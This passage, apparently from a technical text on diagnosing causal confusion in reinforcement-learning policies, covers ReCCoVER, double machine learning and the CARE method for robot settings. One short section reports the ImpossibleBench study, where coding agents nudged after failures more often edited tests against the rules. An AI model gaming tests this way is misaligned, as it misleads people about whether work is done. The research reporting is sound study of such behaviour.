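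Both experiments are weak tests of detection because the confused policies received pure noise in place of the true cue and so could not have used it. The researchers did not test an agent that uses both the light and the car ahead but gives the car too much weight, which would be harder to detect. The evidence for the remedy is also weak. The researchers trained the corrected traffic policy in a world where the other car sometimes runs red lights, and that change alone might have removed the confusion. They also evaluated the policy only with ReCCoVER, which found one critical state to check instead of two.

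### A harder task or a confused policy

ReCCoVER includes comparison policies because a drop in return has two possible explanations. For example, when the destination is forced to a new value, a policy may do badly because it ignores destinations or because the new destination is far away or unreachable. In the second case, every policy does badly, whichever features it uses.

We can separate the two in the delivery robot example. Suppose the engineer makes the floor slippery and sets its finish by coin toss. The shine policy's return falls from 9.0 on grippy floors to 5.5 on slippery ones, a loss of 3.5. The return of the friction policy, the best possible in this example, falls from 10 to 9. Even the best policy therefore loses 1.0 on a slippery floor, and the other 2.5 of the shine policy's loss suggests confusion.

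In general, let $J(\pi, x)$ be the mean return of policy $\pi$ when a factor is forced to $x$, and $J^*(x)$ the best mean return that any policy could get there. When the factor changes from $x$ to $x'$,

$$J(\pi,x) - J(\pi,x') = \underbrace{J^*(x) - J^*(x')}_{\text{the task got harder}} + \underbrace{\big[J^*(x') - J(\pi,x')\big] - \big[J^*(x) - J(\pi,x)\big]}_{\text{the policy fell further behind the best}}.$$

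For the robot this reads 3.5 = 1.0 + (3.5 − 1.0).

The coin toss matters because slipperiness causes the finish, so forcing slipperiness alone changes the finish too and the misleading cue keeps working. If the engineer forces slipperiness but leaves the finish tied to the grip as in the original simulator, the shine policy's return falls only from 9.8 to 8.3, and the excess over the friction policy shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5.

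For a nuisance factor such as the floor's finish, the first term is zero, because the best possible return is the same at every setting. The whole difference of 2.5 between the shine policy's returns on shiny and matt floors is therefore due to the policy, and the engineer can tell this without a second policy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to camera images in *Embodied Interpretability*. They divide an image into the robot, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and everything else, such as wall colours, reflections and stray objects. The ideal action depends only on the first two, so they treat any influence of the rest on a learned policy as a spurious correlation. They measure that influence by blurring random patches and recording how much the predicted action changes. A changed action doesn't always lower the return, so this measurement can warn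 of a problem but doesn't show how much return is lost.

The shortcut works only if the factor really is a nuisance. A new camera angle doesn't change the physics, but it can hide an object or make it hard to recognise. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* by looking at what the failing robot did. They trained policies that act on images and written instructions, showing one group of simulated tasks only from the left and another only from the right, and then swapped the views. Their baseline policy never completed the instructed task. Difficulty in seeing could explain that, but the policy frequently carried out a task from the group shown from that view in training. Their measure of this substitution was 0.73. With training designed to remove the influence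 of the viewpoint, it fell to 0.05, and success rose from 0 to 0.58.

### Finding something to compare with

Testing a task-relevant factor, such as slipperiness or a destination, requires a reference policy to compare the agent with. The ideal reference is the best possible policy, but that is rarely available, so ReCCoVER uses the best of its masked policies instead. If one of them does well, the altered task is solvable and the agent's failure was avoidable. If they all fail, the task may be impossible or they may all share the agent's confusion, and ReCCoVER does not report confusion in either case.

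The substitute should also differ from the agent only in the features it sees. In the taxi experiment, the masked network had twice as many hidden units as the agent and a replay buffer 32 times as large. Suau and colleagues found that buffer size alone can determine whether a DQN agent picks up a misleading habit. In a test of an ordinarily trained agent, a difference between the two policies could therefore come from the buffer as well as the mask.

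*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of comparison for a different purpose, to generate training environments that are hard for an agent but not impossible. Its program trains two agents in the same environments and searches for those where the second agent's return most exceeds the first's. Both agents fail in an impossible environment, so the gap there is zero and the program does not favor it. The gap approximates the first agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, which is the quantity in square brackets above. Computing regret exactly requires the optimal policy for every environment, which *No Regrets* (2024) calls intractable in complex settings.

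*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) approximates regret with a score that is zero for any environment the agent has never solved, on the assumption that it cannot be solved. This is reasonable when the aim is to avoid wasting training time, but as a diagnostic rule it would miss the worst failures, such as a taxi that never delivers a passenger to a changed destination.

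Another way to tell whether a failure was avoidable, which requires no second policy, is to test the same policy on an easier version of the task. If the policy copes with a situation but fails when the situation gets easier, for example when a car disappears from the road ahead, the failure was avoidable. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) develop this method in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* and test it on three simulated games. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, they found that at least half of the policy's failures in their test states were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a fault would have been badly misleading. In a small driving game, where they could compute the right answers, the method found on average 553 of 589 faulty states.

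The delivery robot fails this test too. On a shiny floor, the shine policy earns 9 if the floor is slippery and 8 if it is grippy, although grip makes docking easier. But a policy that always brakes early earns the same two returns, so the test proves that the policy has a fault but doesn't identify the cue behind it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) also made tasks easier, and had people play them to check that they were easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes Atari games by editing the console's memory while the game runs. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, played it, and then played an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bankheist and MsPacman. The trained agents mostly did much worse on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms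 tested, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

One of their examples, the game Pong, involves a confusion that nobody planted, unlike the taxi and traffic experiments. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents can learn to place their own paddle by looking at the opponent's. The HackAtari version freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent, which leaves the ball as easy to return as before. Hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour lowers the agent's score. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent would not have revealed the problem, since they highlight the ball and both paddles.

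People are an imperfect standard for judging agents because they have a lifetime of experience with moving objects. An agent that fails when the cars in Freeway stand still may be following the wrong cue, or it may never have seen a stationary car. The same doubt applies to ReCCoVER because it favors rarely visited states, although its masked policies, unlike people, learned in the same environment as the agent.

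### Where the method stops working

ReCCoVER's two test worlds are small and discrete, and the computation it needs grows quickly in larger ones because each added feature doubles the number of subsets, as with the 2019 masks. The taxi's five features have 32 subsets and the traffic task's six have 64. Gajcin and Dusparic trained on four of the taxi subsets and three of the traffic subsets, which they picked because each let the agent learn at least part of the task, and the right answer was already among them. De Haan and colleagues compressed a Pong frame into 30 numbers, which have over a billion subsets. With that many candidates and noisy returns, some masked policy would also beat the agent by luck in almost any altered environment.

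Somebody must also name the features in advance, and the simulator must be able to set each one separately. Neither is a problem in a grid world that stores a destination as a number, but a policy that works from camera images may rely on a reflection that no simulator variable represents. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) describe *Gimitest*, an open-source tool that can help with the factors the simulator does represent. It can modify an environment whenever the agent resets it or takes a step, and it can have GPT-4 read the environment's source code and list its parameters, such as gravity and pole length in a pole-balancing task. The tool generates and runs the altered episodes, but the user still chooses the reference. Gross and colleagues say that mature, unified tools for testing policies do not yet exist.

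ReCCoVER can also miss errors because it tests the agent only in states where its value function peaks, and for only one or three steps. The delivery robot must decide when to brake while it is still some distance from the dock, but it is penalized for a bad decision only when it slides past. A test that ended after the braking decision would record no loss, and a test that began next to the dock would start too late to include the decision.

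Gajcin and Dusparic did the remaining steps by hand. They checked the critical states, inspected the flagged environments, and found that the trouble began once the passenger was aboard. They describe the work as exploratory and list automating these steps as future work. By 2023, Gajcin was focusing on a different kind of explanation, according to her dissertation summary, *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

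ReCCoVER's result is also qualitative. It marks a state as confused when another policy does "significantly better", and Gajcin and Dusparic leave the threshold to be set for each task. Because the method deliberately selects rare states, the number of flagged states doesn't measure how often the agent will meet such states or how much return it will lose on average. Estimating either quantity requires episodes drawn from a stated distribution of conditions.

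## Estimating a factor's effect on return with double machine learning

ReCCoVER can flag situations in which a policy fails, but a developer also wants to know how much a factor lowers return on average. If the simulator draws every factor independently, the difference in mean returns estimates this average causal effect (ACE), as in the coin-toss experiment on the floor's finish. Double machine learning (DML) is for episodes in which the factors varied together. An analyst uses flexible models to predict the factor and the return from the other recorded variables, and then measures how the two sets of prediction errors relate.

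When the factors are independent, DML only adds precision. In the coin-toss experiment, with 100 episodes on each finish, most of the standard error of 0.4 comes from the matt floors, where the return is 10 or 2 depending on the grip. Recording the grip and adjusting for it cuts the standard error to 0.32. Reaching 0.32 without the adjustment would take about 320 episodes instead of 200.

### Logs and curricula

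Factors are correlated in a log when someone's habit links them, as the scene designers linked shine to slipperiness. They can also be correlated by a curriculum, which changes the simulator's settings as training proceeds. Suppose 20% of floors are shiny in the first half of training, when the policy earns 4 on any floor, and 80% are shiny in the second half, when the improved policy earns 9 on any floor. Over the whole log, shiny floors average a return of 8 and matt floors average 5. The finish has no effect in either half, but the plain comparison gives +3 because the stage of training influences both the finish and the return.

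The analyst can adjust for the stage of training if the log records it. The result is still an average over many versions of the policy, most of which no longer exist, so logged episodes of one frozen policy are more useful. A curriculum has an advantage over a designer's habit because the program can record the probability with which it chose each setting. DML needs those probabilities, and the analyst has to estimate them if they weren't recorded.

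### One hundred logged episodes

Suppose the delivery robot's log holds 100 episodes in the same proportions as the original simulator. Fifty floors are slippery, of which 45 are shiny, and fifty are grippy, of which 45 are matt. The plain comparison of shiny and matt floors gives −0.3, as before.

DML first uses grip alone to predict each episode's shininess and return. The predicted shininess is the share of shiny floors, which is 0.1 among grippy floors and 0.9 among slippery ones. The predicted return is the mean return, which is 9.8 on grippy floors and 8.3 on slippery ones. Subtracting each prediction from the actual value leaves two remainders per episode.

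| Floor | Episodes | Shine minus predicted shine | Return minus predicted return | Product | Square of shine remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grippy, matt | 45 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 10 − 9.8 = 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Grippy, shiny | 5 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 8 − 9.8 = −1.8 | −1.62 | 0.81 |
| Slippery, shiny | 45 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 9 − 8.3 = 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Slippery, matt | 5 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 2 − 8.3 = −6.3 | 5.67 | 0.81 |

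The last step fits a line through the remainders. Its slope is the sum of the products of the factor and return remainders over all 100 episodes, divided by the sum of the squared factor remainders. This gives 22.5/9 = +2.5, which is the true ACE.

Subtracting the part of the finish that the grip explains leaves mostly the designers' occasional departures from their usual pairing of finish and grip. The ten floors whose finish doesn't match their grip contribute 8.1 of the 9 units in the denominator, so the analyst is in effect using them as a small accidental experiment.

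### The general method

The standard reference is Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. They begin with a partially linear model. In the notation of the robot example, with *T* for the factor, *R* for the return and *X* for all the recorded confounders, it is

$$R = \theta T + h(X) + U, \quad E[U \mid X, T] = 0, \qquad\qquad T = m(X) + V, \quad E[V \mid X] = 0.$$

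The factor adds the same amount θ to the return whatever *X* is, and *X* can affect the return in any way through the unknown function *h*. The second equation describes how the confounders influence the factor. If *T* is 0 or 1, then *m*(*X*) is the probability that *T* is 1.

The analyst estimates *m*(*X*) and the mean return ℓ(*X*) = E[*R* | *X*] with any suitable learning method, such as random forests or neural networks, and then computes

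$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \big(T_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\big(R_i - \hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(T_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

This is the calculation in the table. With one confounder that takes two values, each of the two models is just a mean for each kind of floor. A real simulator log might contain dozens of variables, some of them images, and then the quality of the models matters.

#### Why two models

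An analyst could fit only one model, estimating *h*(*X*), subtracting it from the return, and relating the remainder directly to *T*. In the robot's log, the correct *h* is 9.55 on grippy floors and 6.05 on slippery ones, and with those values this shortcut also gives 2.5. But flexible models never estimate *h* exactly. They use regularisation to avoid fitting noise, and it typically pulls predictions towards the overall average. The next table shows both estimates when every fitted model pulls its predictions part of the way to the average.

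| Pull towards the average | One model | Two models (DML) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 2.43 | 2.48 |
| 10% | 2.36 | 2.42 |
| 20% | 2.22 | 2.21 |

The one-model error is proportional to the pull, so halving the pull halves that error. The DML error falls to about a quarter, because it depends on products of the models' mistakes. DML has no advantage at a pull of 20%, and it is more accurate only once the models are reasonably good.

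This property is called Neyman orthogonality. DML finds the θ for which the average of the following score is zero:

$$\psi = \big(R - \ell(X) - \theta\,(T - m(X))\big)\big(T - m(X)\big).$$

Now suppose the two models are slightly off, by λΔℓ(*X*) and λΔ*m*(*X*), where λ is a small number. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, work out how fast the average score changes as λ moves away from zero:

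$$E\big[-\Delta\ell\,(T-m) \;-\; \Delta m\,(R-\ell) \;+\; 2\theta\,\Delta m\,(T-m)\big] = 0.$$

Each term multiplies a function of *X* by a remainder that averages zero for every value of *X*, so all three vanish. In the one-model version, the corresponding rate is the average of −Δ*h*(*X*)·*T*, which isn't zero when the factor is related to the confounders. Chernozhukov and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation using random forests. The one-model estimates were badly biased, while the DML estimates from the same data clustered around the true value.

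#### Cross-fitting

A flexible model can also memorise. If the models see an episode during fitting, they may reproduce its finish and its return almost exactly, leaving remainders close to zero that contain little but the models' own errors. DML avoids this with cross-fitting:

1. The analyst divides the episodes at random into several groups.
2. For each group, they fit both models on all the other groups.
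3. They use those models to compute the remainders for the group that was left out.
4. They pool the remainders from all groups and compute θ once.

Every episode contributes to the estimate, but no model predicts an episode it was trained on. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that dividing the episodes into four or five groups worked better than two in a variety of examples. Because the estimate depends a little on the random division, they recommend repeating the procedure with different divisions and reporting the median. Episodes that share a scene or a random seed should go into the same group, since training on one of them gives a model partial information about the others.

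Ahrens and colleagues measured the error that memorising can cause by simulating 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each, in which the true effect was zero. Estimating the effect required instruments, which are variables that shift the factor but influence the outcome only through it. Only six of the 200 candidate instruments influenced the factor. Boosted trees, a common learning method, gave an average estimate of 0.37 without cross-fitting, and none of the 1,000 nominal 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average estimate was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero.

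#### How good the two models must be

The usual rule of thumb is that each model's error must fall faster than *N*^(−1/4), where *N* is the number of episodes. Collecting 16 times as many episodes must therefore at least halve each model's error. Because this condition describes a trend, an analyst can't check it from a single log. The exact condition for the formula above is that the factor model's error, multiplied by the sum of both models' errors, falls faster than *N*^(−1/2), so even a very accurate model of the return can't make up for a poor model of the factor.

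If the engineer knows the probabilities *m*(*X*) because a program drew the settings, the condition is much weaker. The return model only has to converge to the truth as the data grows, however slowly. This is the practical reason to have a curriculum log the probabilities it uses to draw settings.

Ahrens and colleagues are cautious when the probabilities are unknown. Many of the theoretical guarantees don't cover learning methods at their default settings, and no known method converges fast enough for a completely unrestricted function of many variables. They reanalysed a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job on an online labour platform, with the text of the job posts among the confounders. Different reasonable learning methods gave estimates far enough apart to change the conclusion. Ahrens and colleagues advise comparing several methods by their errors on left-out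 data, which cross-fitting already produces.

#### The confidence interval

If the models are good enough, the analyst can ignore the fact that they were estimated. Writing $\hat V_i$ for the shine remainder and $\hat U_i$ for the distance of an episode's return remainder from the fitted line, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat V_i^2\, \hat U_i^2}}{\sum_i \hat V_i^2},$$

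and the 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. For the robot's log, the standard error is 1.28 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 5.01. The estimate is exactly right, but the log can't quite rule out that shine has no effect. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the ten mismatched floors. If chance had produced three shiny grippy floors and seven matt slippery ones instead of five of each, the estimate would have been 4.1.

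### Effects that differ from floor to floor

The partially linear model assumes that shine changes the return by the same amount everywhere. This is false for the shine policy, because shine adds 7 points on slippery floors and subtracts 2 on grippy ones. The formula then returns an average of the two effects, weighting each kind of floor by its number of episodes times *m*(1 − *m*), which is largest where the finish is least predictable. In the log above, the weights happen to be equal, at 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5 for each kind of floor, so the answer matches the ACE.

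Suppose the designers had instead given half of the grippy floors a shine, so that the log holds 25 grippy matt floors, 25 grippy shiny, 45 slippery shiny and 5 slippery matt. The weights become 12.5 for grippy floors and 4.5 for slippery ones, and the formula returns

$$\frac{12.5 \times (-2) + 4.5 \times 7}{12.5 + 4.5} = \frac{6.5}{17} = 0.38.$$

Half the floors are still slippery, so the ACE is still 2.5. More data won't help, since the estimate converges to 0.38.

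The remedy is a different score, which lets the effect vary freely with *X*. Let μ(*t*, *X*) be the mean return when the factor is *t* and the confounders are *X*. For every episode the analyst computes

$$\psi_i = \hat\mu(1,X_i) - \hat\mu(0,X_i) + \frac{T_i\,\big(R_i - \hat\mu(1,X_i)\big)}{\hat m(X_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)\big(R_i - \hat\mu(0,X_i)\big)}{1 - \hat m(X_i)},$$

and the estimated ACE is the mean of these values. The first two terms are the return model's own estimate of the effect. The fractions correct it using the return model's errors, and they give more weight to episodes whose finish was unlikely for that kind of floor. A matt slippery floor in the original log has a probability of 0.1, so its error counts ten times.

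Statisticians call this score doubly robust because it can recover the effect when only one of the two models is correct, as it does on the robot's original log. If the finish model is correct but the return model ignores grip and predicts 8.9 on every shiny floor and 9.2 on every matt one, the return model's own estimate is −0.3. The corrections over the 100 episodes total −45 for the shiny grippy floors, +5 for the shiny slippery ones, −40 for the matt grippy ones and +360 for the matt slippery ones. They add up to 280, or 2.8 per episode, which raises the estimate to 2.5. If instead the return model is correct and the finish model predicts 0.5 for every floor, there are no errors to correct and the estimate is again 2.5. If both models are wrong in these ways, the corrections cancel and the estimate is −0.3, the same as the plain comparison.

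With good models, the standard error of this estimate is the standard deviation of the ψ values divided by √*N*. For the robot's log it is 0.45, compared with 1.28 for the linear version, because the return model now accounts for the difference between the two kinds of floor. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since returns in the example don't vary within a kind of floor. If they varied with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be 0.56.

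### Randomised reviews of AI agents

No published study appears to have used DML to estimate the effect of simulator factors on a trained policy's return. The closest application is to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database search. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used DML to estimate how much it helps to have a second model review an agent's tool call before it runs.

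In their first test, τ-bench Retail, an agent handles the orders and accounts of simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the researchers' program chose at random, with equal probability, whether to execute it directly or send it to a stronger model, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task. For each decision, the researchers computed the doubly robust score with *m* fixed at its known value of 1/2. They cross-fitted the return models in five groups, keeping all decisions from an episode in the same group. Errors in the return model therefore widen the intervals but can't bias the estimate.

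They also fitted a linear model of the effect, using the same residual calculation as in the shiny-floor table, and got nearly identical estimates. Sawarni and colleagues explain that the linear model weights each decision by *m*(1 − *m*), and these weights are all equal when the probability is 1/2 everywhere. In the robot example, the weights were unequal, which produced the 0.38.

A review early in an episode changes what the agent does next, which changes which later calls come up for review. The effect of one review therefore depends on how the program assigns later ones. The researchers estimated this effect both with later reviews still assigned at random and with no later reviews. A simulator factor that changes several times in an episode, such as gusts of wind, would raise the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an extension for such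 sequences called dynamic DML. It assumes that at each step the log records everything that influenced both the setting and the later outcome, and that every relevant setting had some chance of occurring.

In one check of whether engineers can trust estimates from logs, the researchers reused 2,280 randomised episodes to predict the gain from nine policies for reviewing calls, such as reviewing every order-details call and no others. They then ran each policy for 456 new episodes. The predicted and measured gains were positive for all nine policies, their confidence intervals overlapped every time, and the measured gain fell inside the predicted interval for eight. But this was a favourable case, because the program had randomised every decision in the log.

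ImpossibleBench, another test, changed what the environment sent to the agent, which is closer to editing a simulator factor. An agent had up to six attempts at a coding problem, sometimes with contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether it received a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The encouragement raised the rate of rule violations by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) after the first failure and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) when one attempt remained. The effect was only 0.3 points for agents passing fewer than half the tests, and 5.7 points for those passing at least 80%.

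### Averages that hide the confusion

A perfect estimate of the ACE can still mislead, because the ACE changes with the share of slippery floors. If only 10% of floors were slippery, the ACE would be −1.1, and a developer might conclude that shine distracts the robot. If two in nine were slippery, the ACE would be zero, but the finish would still change the return by an average of 3.1 points per floor, raising it on some floors and lowering it on others.

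An estimate can also describe a subset of the episodes. The effect of shine on the floors that were shiny in the log is +6.1, because nine in ten of them were slippery. On the matt floors it would have been −1.1. *Causally Learning an Optimal Rework Policy* (2023) reports a similar gap in chip manufacturing, where engineers choose which production lots to process again. For both products in the data, the DML estimate of the benefit is much higher for the lots they chose than for all lots. Lots already close to the target were unlikely to get the extra step and had less to gain from it. The study's next step was to learn a rule for which lots to rework, since the factory could not have used one average to decide what to do with a particular lot.

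The agent experiments show the same pattern. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing an agent's time and calculation calls raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that builds a timestamp raised it by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). In a simulator, the analyst can similarly estimate the effect separately on slippery and grippy floors, and only has to average the same doubly robust ψ values within each kind of floor.

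An effect can also be missed when a factor has more than two settings. Suppose a lamp in the simulator can be dim, normal or bright, and the policy earns returns of 4, 9 and 4. A straight line fitted to these returns is flat, and the dim and bright returns are equal, so both the linear DML estimate and a comparison of the extremes give zero. For factors that vary continuously, Ahrens and colleagues give a score for the average slope of the return that doesn't assume a linear relationship, but it still averages the rise and the fall together. To find such an effect, the engineer has to compare the settings one by one or plot the return against the setting.

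### Choosing what to adjust for

DML removes the influence of whatever the analyst puts in *X*, so the estimate depends on choosing *X* well, and adding every recorded variable isn't safe. The robot's braking, for example, is a mediator, a variable through which shine acts on the return. Suppose the shine policy follows its rule nine times in ten and does the opposite the rest of the time. The ACE of shine is then +2.0. If the analyst adjusts for braking as well as grip, the estimate is exactly zero, because among robots that braked early on a slippery floor the finish makes no difference. Adjusting for braking removes the behaviour the developer is trying to detect. If the policy always follows its rule, the effect can't be estimated with this adjustment, because braking predicts the finish perfectly.

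The usual protection is to adjust only for variables that were set before the factor. In the simulator, these are the other properties of the scene, not anything the robot does afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues follow this rule and predict each outcome only from what happened before the coin toss.

A variable can also mislead because something unrecorded distorts it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* describes a simulated four-legged robot that learns from demonstrations to cross a windy maze. Its compass reading depends on both its heading and the wind, which the data don't record. When a learning method uses the compass, the resulting policy responds to the wind's effect as if it were a change in heading, and the robot turns into walls when the wind changes. Methods that leave the compass out produce policies that navigate the maze successfully using position, joint angles and velocities.

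The opposite error is to leave out a variable that matters. If the robot's log did not record the grip, the analyst would have nothing to predict the finish from, and DML would return −0.3. A simulator can in principle log every property of a scene, so this error is easier to avoid there than in medicine, economics or logs from real robots.

When a confounder is hidden, an instrument can sometimes replace adjustment. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses this idea to learn a policy from expert demonstrations. In its airline pricing example, an expert sets the profit margin, but the price also varies with operating costs that the expert didn't know at the time and that the data omit. Those costs influence both the recorded situation and the recorded price, so a cloned policy learns to copy noise.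 The expert also knows about seasons and events that are missing from the data.

Their method, DML-IL, relies on the noise being temporary. If the noise at one moment is independent of the noise *k* steps earlier, then the history up to *k* steps ago, $h_{t-k}$, can serve as an instrument for the present. The policy π that they look for satisfies

$$E\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0,$$

where $a_t$ is the expert's recorded action and $h_t$ is the full history. One model learns to generate plausible continuations from $h_{t-k}$. A second network, the policy, learns to predict the generated action from the generated history, which no longer carries the link between the present noise and the present action.

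The researchers trained on 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In the ticket-pricing task, plain cloning earned about as much as a random policy, and DML-IL came closest to the expert. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed, which only the expert could see, while noise disturbed their states and actions. Its advantage shrank as the researchers lengthened the noise from 1 step to 20. At 20 steps in the pricing task, it performed about the same as an earlier instrument-based method that ignores the expert's private knowledge.

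DML-IL assumes that the noise is added to the action and that the user knows *k* or an upper limit for it, which Shao and colleagues say generally cannot be confirmed from data. They treat the causal confusion of the 2019 imitation experiments as a special case of their framework. DML-IL produces a policy but does not estimate any factor's effect on the return.

### Factors that never vary separately

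The doubly robust score divides by *m* and by 1 − *m*, so every kind of floor must have some chance of being shiny and some chance of being matt. Ahrens and colleagues call this condition overlap. If every slippery floor in the log is shiny and every grippy one is matt, all the shine remainders are zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Software may still print a number, but that number will depend on a flexible return model's extrapolation to kinds of floor that aren't in the log.

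Near-perfect links are almost as bad as perfect ones. If the finish matched the grip on 99% of floors, the analyst would need about 1,200 episodes to get the same interval that 100 episodes gave at 90%. A sensible first step is therefore to check the predicted probabilities. If many are close to 0 or 1, the analyst can drop those episodes, but the estimate then describes only the remaining floors.

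In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study a related limit when the real world drifts away from a simulator. A shop that orders the same quantity every week and sells out learns that customers wanted at least that much, but not whether a larger order would have sold too or, if demand has grown, by how much. The researchers prove that no analysis of the collected data can detect a change that affects only situations and actions missing from it. In their simulations of vending machines, deliberately trying other orders on a sample of machines usually paid off once the change in demand had reached many machines, but it cost money when nothing had changed.

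In a simulator, the engineer can keep the existing log and add episodes in which the finish no longer follows the grip, using only computing time. If the grip fully determined the finish in that log, choosing the finish by coin toss in one episode out of five is enough to restore the 90% match of the original example. The engineer also knows the exact probability of each finish in those episodes.

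### Testing many factors

A simulator may have dozens of nuisance factors, and testing them all produces false alarms. If a policy ignores 20 factors and the engineer runs an independent test on each with a 95% interval, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval excludes zero. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 factors, this widens each interval from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

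Sawarni and colleagues say they made no such correction. In ToolSandbox they reported on 49 groups of decisions, many of them overlapping. After a correction for 49 tests, the interval around the 6.9-point effect of reviewing the timestamp tool would include zero. They call that tool a candidate for targeted review and recommend confirming such candidates in new randomised trials, with the comparisons fixed in advance.

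Estimating several factors' effects from one log is harder than estimating one. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that DML extends to several factors if the analyst fits a separate prediction model for each. But Ahrens and colleagues warn that when effects vary, regressions with several factors can produce coefficients that don't approximate the causal effects. If the factors influence one another, the analyst also needs to know the direction of influence before deciding what belongs in *X*. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that some researchers use doubly robust methods to find that direction too.

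An engineer with a simulator can settle most of these doubts by using the log only to shortlist factors, then running the coin-toss experiment on them with fresh random seeds and a separate coin for each factor.

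## Ranking robot settings by their average causal effect

The coin-toss test measures the effect of one factor, but an engineer with dozens of candidates also needs to know which to look at first. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) ranks candidates by their average causal effect (ACE). These are mostly settings of a robot's own software, such as how strongly it avoids obstacles, rather than properties of the world in which a policy learned. The robot follows conventional navigation code, so there is no learned policy that could be confused. *CARE* estimates effects on measures such as energy use and whether the robot reached its targets, instead of on return.

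The navigation software in ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used open-source toolkit, has over 220 settings, and the drone autopilot ArduCopter has 622. *CURE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that attribute about a fifth of software bugs in drones, and over a quarter in self-driving vehicles, to wrong settings.

### From simulated runs to a ranked list

CARE starts with data from 400 runs of a simulated mission, each with randomly drawn settings. In the mission, a Husky, a four-wheeled robot, had to reach five targets by driving past obstacles and through narrow gaps whose positions it was not given. For each run, the researchers recorded the settings, the outcomes (energy and mission success), and intermediate measures such as the distance travelled and the number of times the robot replanned its path.

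From this table the method learns a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

1. It links every variable to every other, then removes the links that the user rules out. Settings cannot cause one another, for example, and an outcome cannot cause a setting.
2. An algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) removes the link between two variables if they are statistically independent, either outright or once other variables are held fixed.
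3. FCI gives the remaining links a direction where the data allow it. If two settings are unrelated overall but become related among runs of equal distance, for instance, both probably influence distance.
4. Some links stay ambiguous, because one variable might cause the other or a hidden variable might cause both. The method looks for a hidden cause with low entropy, meaning that it is fairly predictable. The limit is 80% of the entropy of the less variable of the two. If there is no such cause, it picks the direction that needs less random noise to explain the data.

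The method then starts at each outcome and follows the arrows backwards until it reaches a variable without causes. One such path might run from the obstacle-avoidance weight through distance travelled to energy. For each arrow on a path, from $V_1$ to $V_2$, it computes

$$\text{ACE}(V_2, V_1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\Big(E[V_2 \mid do(V_1 = y)] - E[V_2 \mid do(V_1 = x)]\Big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are values that $V_1$ can take and $N$ is the number of such values. A path's score is the average over its $K$ arrows:

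$$P_{\text{ACE}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum \text{ACE}(v_j, v_i).$$

The paths with the highest scores contain the settings that the engineer should examine first.

The formulas as printed have two weaknesses. If the sum includes every pair in both orders, the differences cancel to zero, so the calculation must count each pair once or use absolute differences. More seriously, the formulas average the effects along a path, but in a chain of proportional effects the total effect is the product of those effects. Suppose one step of setting A adds 10 replannings, each using 0.01 units of energy, while one step of setting B adds 1 metre, which uses 2 units. A changes the energy by 0.1 and B changes it by 2. But the average of 10 and 0.01 is about 5, and the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the path score puts A first.

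### What replaces randomisation

Hossen and colleagues drew the settings at random, so their 400 runs are a randomised experiment on the settings, although they call the data observational. Comparing the mean energy at a setting's different values can therefore estimate its total effect on energy without a causal graph.

Nobody randomised the intermediate measures, though, so a plain comparison of them can mislead. In one experiment, missions in which the path planner failed more often were more likely to succeed. After adjustment for a confounder, the cost of the obstacles along the route, missions with more planner failures were less likely to succeed.

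To estimate the effects of such measures, CARE relies on assumptions instead of a coin toss:

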